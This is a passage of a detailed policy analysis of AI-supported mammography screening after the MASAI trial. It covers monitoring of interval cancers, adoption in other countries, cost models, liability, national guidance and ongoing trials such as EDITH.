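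Neither measure shows directly whether the clinic is missing cancers. To check for that, it can first look at the number of screen-detected cancers, but even a 20% fall takes about a year to show reliably. The safety limit in MASAI, 3 cancers per 1,000 women, would be far too low for this clinic, because it corresponds to 90 cancers a year and any number below about 165 should prompt an investigation.

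Having a second radiologist reread a random 10% of single-read examinations, to find missed cancers sooner, would reveal less than one missed cancer a year from about 2,800 readings at the rate in the worked example. A clinic would learn more by testing its radiologists on stored examinations that had low scores but came from women with cancer.

Checking whether the software works equally well for different groups of women is harder still. Kelly and colleagues estimate that this requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, about as many as the whole clinic finds in a year.

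Interval cancers are the most important measure, but the count for one year's screening is complete only two years after that year ends. If the rate rose by 20%, the increase that MASAI was designed to rule out, the clinic would have about 61 interval cancers a year instead of 51. That is within the usual range, and the clinic would have only about a one in four chance of noticing the rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing the periods before and after installation, the clinic would need about 250,000 women in each period, or more than eight years of screening for each.

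Comparing the clinic's interval cancer rate with its neighbours' is a poor alternative. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports the rates at ten Norwegian centres between 2004 and 2021, when radiologists read without AI. They ranged from 1.3 to 2.1 per 1,000, a wider spread than chance alone would produce, so one clinic could have 40% more interval cancers than another for reasons unrelated to AI.

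Pooling results from several clinics works much better, provided that each clinic is compared with its own past. Ten clinics of this size would expect 510 interval cancers from a year's screening, with a usual range of 466 to 554. A 20% rise would bring the number to about 612, well above that range. Interval cancers are therefore best monitored across a region or a country.

A single clinic can still learn from each interval cancer by recording the risk score, how many radiologists read the mammogram and whether the software had marked the right place. If radiologists had dismissed a correct mark in 15 of the clinic's 51 interval cancers, the clinic would have a problem it could act on, even if the total looked normal.

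## Deciding whether to adopt it in another country

The MASAI result comes from a single Swedish unit where two radiologists normally read every mammogram and recall about 2% of women. A screening authority in another country first has to work out which parts of the result depend on those conditions.

| | MASAI | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers per mammogram without AI | Two | Two | One |
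| Women recalled | About 2% | About 4% | About 10% |
| Images | Ordinary mammograms | Ordinary mammograms | Mostly tomosynthesis |
| Makes of machine | One | Several | Several |
| Usual ages | 40 to 74 | 50 to 70 | From 40 |
| Time between screenings | 18 to 24 months | Three years | One or two years |

### Programmes with two readers

Triage should reduce readings by a similar share in any programme with double reading, because the reduction depends almost entirely on how many examinations get one reader instead of two. The effect on cancer detection and false positives is harder to predict, because the women screened may differ from those in MASAI. Norway and Germany, for example, start screening at 50, so the women there are older on average.

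Britain's three-year screening interval increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm of adopting AI-supported screening. Under the simple model of lead time used earlier, with an average of six years, 28% of the extra cancers that radiologists find with AI would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years and 39% within three. Finding them would therefore prevent more interval cancers in Britain than in Sweden. But a cancer that a single reader misses would have an extra year to grow before the next screening. Britain also uses some specially trained radiographers as readers, whereas all of MASAI's readers were radiologists.

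A programme also has to consider whether its readers would still get enough practice. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that each reader read 3,500 to 11,000 mammograms a year. If each reader's workload fell by 44%, a radiologist who now reads 5,000 would read about 2,800, which is below the suggested minimum. A programme with many such readers would have to divide the work among fewer people to stay within the guidelines.

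Ethnicity is a gap for every country, because the MASAI researchers did not record it.

### Where one radiologist already reads alone

In American clinics, one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. For every 1,000 women in MASAI, ordinary double reading took 2,075 readings, including those at consensus meetings, and AI-supported reading took 1,155. An American clinic already does only about 1,000 readings for the same number of women. If it adopted the whole MASAI method, including the consensus meetings and a second reader for exams the AI scores 10, its radiologists would do about 15% more readings.

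The clinic might still want AI support to find more cancers. It would then need to know how one radiologist with AI compares with one without, which MASAI did not test. The American reference service epocrates describes the method as "AI-enabled single reading", but most of the cancers in MASAI were in examinations that two radiologists had read. The gain in an American clinic could be larger than MASAI's 29%, because a radiologist working alone has no colleague to catch an oversight. It could also be smaller, because no second radiologist reads the most suspicious images.

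Recall rates differ even more. In the 2007 American evaluation of computer-aided detection, about 10% of women without cancer had a false positive before clinics installed the software, compared with 1.4% in MASAI's control group. Only 7.2% of women in MASAI scored 10, so American radiologists already recall a larger share of women than the software would put in its top group. A low score might reassure them into recalling fewer women, or the software's marks might lead them to recall even more. MASAI's results are little help in predicting which would happen, because its radiologists recalled so few women to begin with.

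Most American screening also uses tomosynthesis, which MASAI did not test. Yao and Chae report that an AI system achieved an AUC of 0.93 on Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations, counting screen-detected and interval cancers together, while Transpara version 1.7 achieved 0.91 on ordinary mammograms from the same national programme. AI therefore seems able to sort tomosynthesis images about as well, but the tomosynthesis test used stored images. Tomosynthesis matters in Europe too, because the European Commission's guidelines suggest it over ordinary mammography, though with very low certainty.

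### What the saved readings are worth

The best estimates of cost come from models, and their answers depend heavily on a few assumptions.

Reading a mammogram is cheap in Sweden. Lyth and colleagues assumed that a radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads 29 examinations an hour, or €2.70 per reading, and that the AI licence costs €1.90 per examination. MASAI's method saved 0.92 readings per woman, worth about €2.50, so the net saving at these prices is about €0.60 per woman, or less than half a million euros a year for all of Sweden. Linköping University Hospital, which has used Transpara since 2021, assigns a second reader to every examination with a score of 8 or more, and under that rule the licence costs as much as the saved readings are worth.

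Almost all the benefit in the Swedish model comes from better health. Lyth and colleagues estimated that AI support adds 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. One QALY is a year in full health, so this is about four days of full health per woman. They also estimated that AI support saves €59 per woman, mostly from treating less advanced cancer.

These figures are based on the assumption that every extra cancer found with AI would otherwise have been an interval cancer. AI support would then prevent about one interval cancer per 1,000 screenings, or nearly half of all interval cancers. In MASAI, the difference was 0.2 per 1,000. If the benefits shrink in proportion, AI support would add about 2 QALYs per 1,000 women and save about €12 per woman.

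The same assumption excludes overdiagnosis, which is expensive. Lyth and colleagues put the cost of the first year of treatment at €12,652 for any cancer that has not spread to distant organs. If 5 to 25 of MASAI's extra cancers were overdiagnosed, treating them would cost €1.20 to €6 per woman screened, or two to ten times the saving on reading mammograms.

A British model produces a larger saving on reading and a much smaller health gain. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, used the accuracy figures from ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study in which AI could replace one radiologist. They estimated that replacing one radiologist with AI would save £31 over the lifetime of each woman invited and add 0.00019 QALYs, less than two hours in full health. They assumed that cancers found with AI have the same mix of stages and the same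 rate of overdiagnosis as other screen-detected cancers.

The saving depends on Hill and Roadevin's figure of £25.11 for the staff cost of one reading. At Linköping's pace, a reader would have to cost £728 an hour to reach that figure. Lyth and colleagues consider the cost of a British reading comparable to that of an outsourced Swedish one, which is €4.80. Hill and Roadevin put the cost of AI at £5.91 per examination, made up of a £2.02 licence and £3.89 for computing, governance and staff time. If a British reading costs closer to €4.80, replacing it with AI would cost more than it saved. Hill and Roadevin found that replacing one reader with AI remained cost-effective even if AI cost twice as much, but they kept the cost of a reading at £25.11 in that test.

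The models also give different results for using AI alone. Hill and Roadevin found it the most cost-effective option, with 100% probability. But in their model AI alone finds slightly more cancers than two radiologists, whereas in ScreenTrustCAD it flagged slightly fewer. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* reports that AI alone missed fewer cancers than double reading (85 against 144) but cost 1.35 million Singapore dollars more and caused many more false positives. In that model, AI-assisted radiologists were the best value.

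An authority can check the easier part of the calculation itself by timing its readers and asking for a quote for the AI software. If its reading costs are close to Sweden's, saving money is a poor reason to adopt the method, and a better one is to free radiologists who are hard to replace.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

MASAI offers no evidence on who should bear the consequences if a radiologist reading alone misses a cancer, and the answer depends on national law.

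Under Sweden's no-fault patient insurance, a woman can be compensated for an avoidable injury without proving negligence, so it matters less whether the radiologist, the region or the manufacturer was to blame. In the United States she would normally have to sue and show negligence, and a radiologist who had cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious would be an obvious defendant. MASAI's radiologists cleared about 60% of the examinations labelled 10H. American radiologists may be afraid of being sued if they do the same, which could raise recalls in a way that could not be predicted from the trial.

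Manufacturers sell the software as an aid, which leaves the decision, and usually the responsibility, with the radiologist or the employer. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A woman claiming under it would still have to show that the software was defective. A low score for one cancer is weak evidence of a defect, because every version of the software gives some cancers a low score.

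Before starting, an authority can remove some of the uncertainty by stating in writing that single reading of low-scoring examinations is the programme's policy and not the radiologist's choice. It also has to decide how long to keep the scores and marks, and whether to tell a woman with an interval cancer what score her mammogram had. *Status Mammografiprogrammet* (2026), a set of slides from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health (FHI), lists the duty to inform women with interval cancer as an agenda item for the Norwegian programme's radiology group in February 2026.

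### What health authorities recommend

The European Commission's guidelines suggest adding AI to double reading, but suggest against replacing double reading with a single reader and AI. Both recommendations are conditional and based on evidence of very low certainty. According to the Commission's list of meetings, the panel decided on these recommendations in July 2023, two and a half years before MASAI's final result.

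Neither recommendation fits MASAI's triage, which combines single and double reading. The European Commission (2026) reported in May that a group of 12 experts had started to review the AI recommendations and develop new ones.

Ten Italian scientific societies recommend using AI to decide which mammograms get one reader and which get two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. The guidelines are non-binding and keep the European advice against replacing the second radiologist with AI. The recommendation, as Bertolaccini and colleagues quote it, also covers tomosynthesis, which MASAI did not test.

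Other countries are at very different stages:

- **Sweden.** The national recommendation of 2023 described AI support as a possible future development, and the regions have since moved ahead on their own. An advisory council in Region Skåne (2024), where MASAI took place, concluded that programmes may use AI with one radiologist if they follow up the results. It rated the evidence low to moderate. Sjödin (2025), in slides for the Swedish Breast Cancer Association, lists Skåne, Värmland, Halland, Jämtland and Västernorrland among the regions due to introduce AI-supported reading. A Stockholm hospital has replaced one of its two readers with AI to clear backlogs, according to Healthcare in Europe (2026).
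- **Denmark.** Radiologists already use AI in routine screening in at least part of the country.
- **Norway.** The programme is testing AI in randomised trials before deciding.
- **Germany.** The push has come from researchers. Alexander Katalinic, who worked on the PRAIM study, argues that PRAIM and MASAI justify giving up human double reading when AI is in use. He was speaking in AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*, an article sponsored by the equipment maker Hologic.
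- **Britain.** The UK National Screening Committee makes recommendations on major changes to screening. An evidence review and position statement from the committee have replaced the *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021). In 2023 it invited researchers to lead a prospective evaluation, as Given-Wilson (2023) announced in *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening*.
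- **United States.** The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres, added AI to its guidelines in 2026, but for a different purpose. Radiology Business' *New guidelines recommend AI-based breast cancer risk assessments* explains that the network recommends using AI to estimate a woman's risk of *future* breast cancer from her mammogram. That is no endorsement of AI for deciding how many radiologists should read it.

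### Trials still running

The largest trial is EDITH in Britain, with a planned 660,000 women at about 30 centres. It has funding of £11 million and will test five AI systems, according to BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three equal groups:

- ordinary double reading
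- one human reader, with AI in place of the second
- AI triage to one or two readers, much as in MASAI, except that the highest-scoring examinations always go to arbitration.

The researchers randomise whole clinic days rather than individual women, and each centre uses one AI system, chosen at random. They will also compare results by ethnicity, breast density and make of machine, which would fill several gaps in MASAI's evidence.

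EDITH's two main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls. The researchers want to show that AI finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a target taken from MASAI, without adding more than two recalls per 1,000. Each extra cancer found at screening requires a recall, so unless false positives fall, meeting the detection target uses half the recall allowance. MASAI had 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 women with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 fewer to 3.2 more. Because the upper limit is above two, MASAI would have failed EDITH's recall test. If recalls rise by the same amount in British centres, EDITH will probably fail it too, even with 220,000 women in each group. The screening committee would then have to decide whether the extra cancers found were worth the extra recalls.

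EDITH recruits from May 2026 to November 2028 and should report detection results in 2029. Interval cancers are a secondary outcome and need three more years of follow-up, so those results are unlikely before 2032, but they will be much more precise than MASAI's. If triage makes no difference and interval cancers are as common as in MASAI, EDITH has about a 70% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in them, whereas MASAI had less than a 25% chance. EDITH has only about a 40% chance of detecting a real 12% reduction, because the women are divided among three groups. Both of EDITH's chances will be higher if, as expected, the three-year screening interval produces more interval cancers.

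Norway should have results sooner, possibly in 2027. Its trial (NCT06032390) began in November 2024 with a target of 150,000 women, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*. By February 2026 it had recruited about 68,000, and 79% of the women asked had agreed to take part. The trial will test whether AI-assisted reading is non-inferior, in the number of screen-detected cancers, to reading by two independent radiologists who never see the AI's output. The registered completion date for that part is November 2026, although slides from February 2026 set a recruitment target for the end of the year. The final completion date is June 2033.

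MASAI has already found more screen-detected cancers with AI support, so another good result on these would add less than the Norwegian figures on interval cancers. Those figures will be valuable because they come from several centres and an older group of women.

The most relevant trial for American clinics is PRISM, which compares tomosynthesis read with and without an FDA-cleared AI tool and measures cancer detection and recall rates, according to TrialX's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers will also ask patients and radiologists for their views on AI. MASAI doesn't provide this comparison for countries where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. The comparison is important because more than 40 million women have mammograms in the United States each year, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Artificial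 Intelligence Intervention for Improving Interpretation of Screening Mammography*.

### Adopting now or waiting

Gommers and colleagues conclude that clinics may consider introducing AI-supported reading. ecancer reports that they think the case for it is strongest where there are staff shortages. According to figures that Hill and Roadevin cite, Britain has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, and about a quarter of its breast radiologists are likely to retire within five years.

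AI-supported screening saves radiologists less time than "44% fewer readings" suggests. In a country that reads 750,000 examinations a year, it would save about 690,000 readings. At 29 to 50 readings an hour, that is the work of roughly 9 to 15 full-time radiologists, and probably fewer, because most of the readings it removes are easy ones.

A small service, however, may need the staff time saved by AI to keep screening on schedule. Västernorrland in northern Sweden screens about 25,000 women a year and has several experienced radiologists close to retirement, according to Onkologi i Sverige's *AI-stöd i mammografiscreening* (2025). Triage would save about half a full-time post there. If the region couldn't fill that post, women would face delays or have their mammograms read by only one reader without AI. AI-supported reading looks considerably better against those alternatives than against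 well-staffed double reading.

There are also substantial reasons to wait. MASAI is one trial at one reading unit, with one version of one product. It has no data on deaths, and none yet from the next screening round. Waiting for data on deaths makes little sense, because none of the trials under way is likely to settle that question soon. It is more reasonable to wait a year or two for the Norwegian detection results, the next MASAI round and the new European recommendations, and a well-staffed programme would lose very little by waiting that long.

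A two-reader programme that is running out of radiologists has good enough grounds to start now. It could begin by using AI-supported reading on randomly chosen clinic days and ordinary double reading on the others, as in EDITH. This would give up half the reduction in radiologists' workload at first, but the programme would learn how the method works with its own women and machines. A country with 750,000 examinations a year could stop randomising after 12 months. Two years later, if AI support made no difference to interval cancers, the country would have about a 90% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in them, which MASAI only narrowly excluded.
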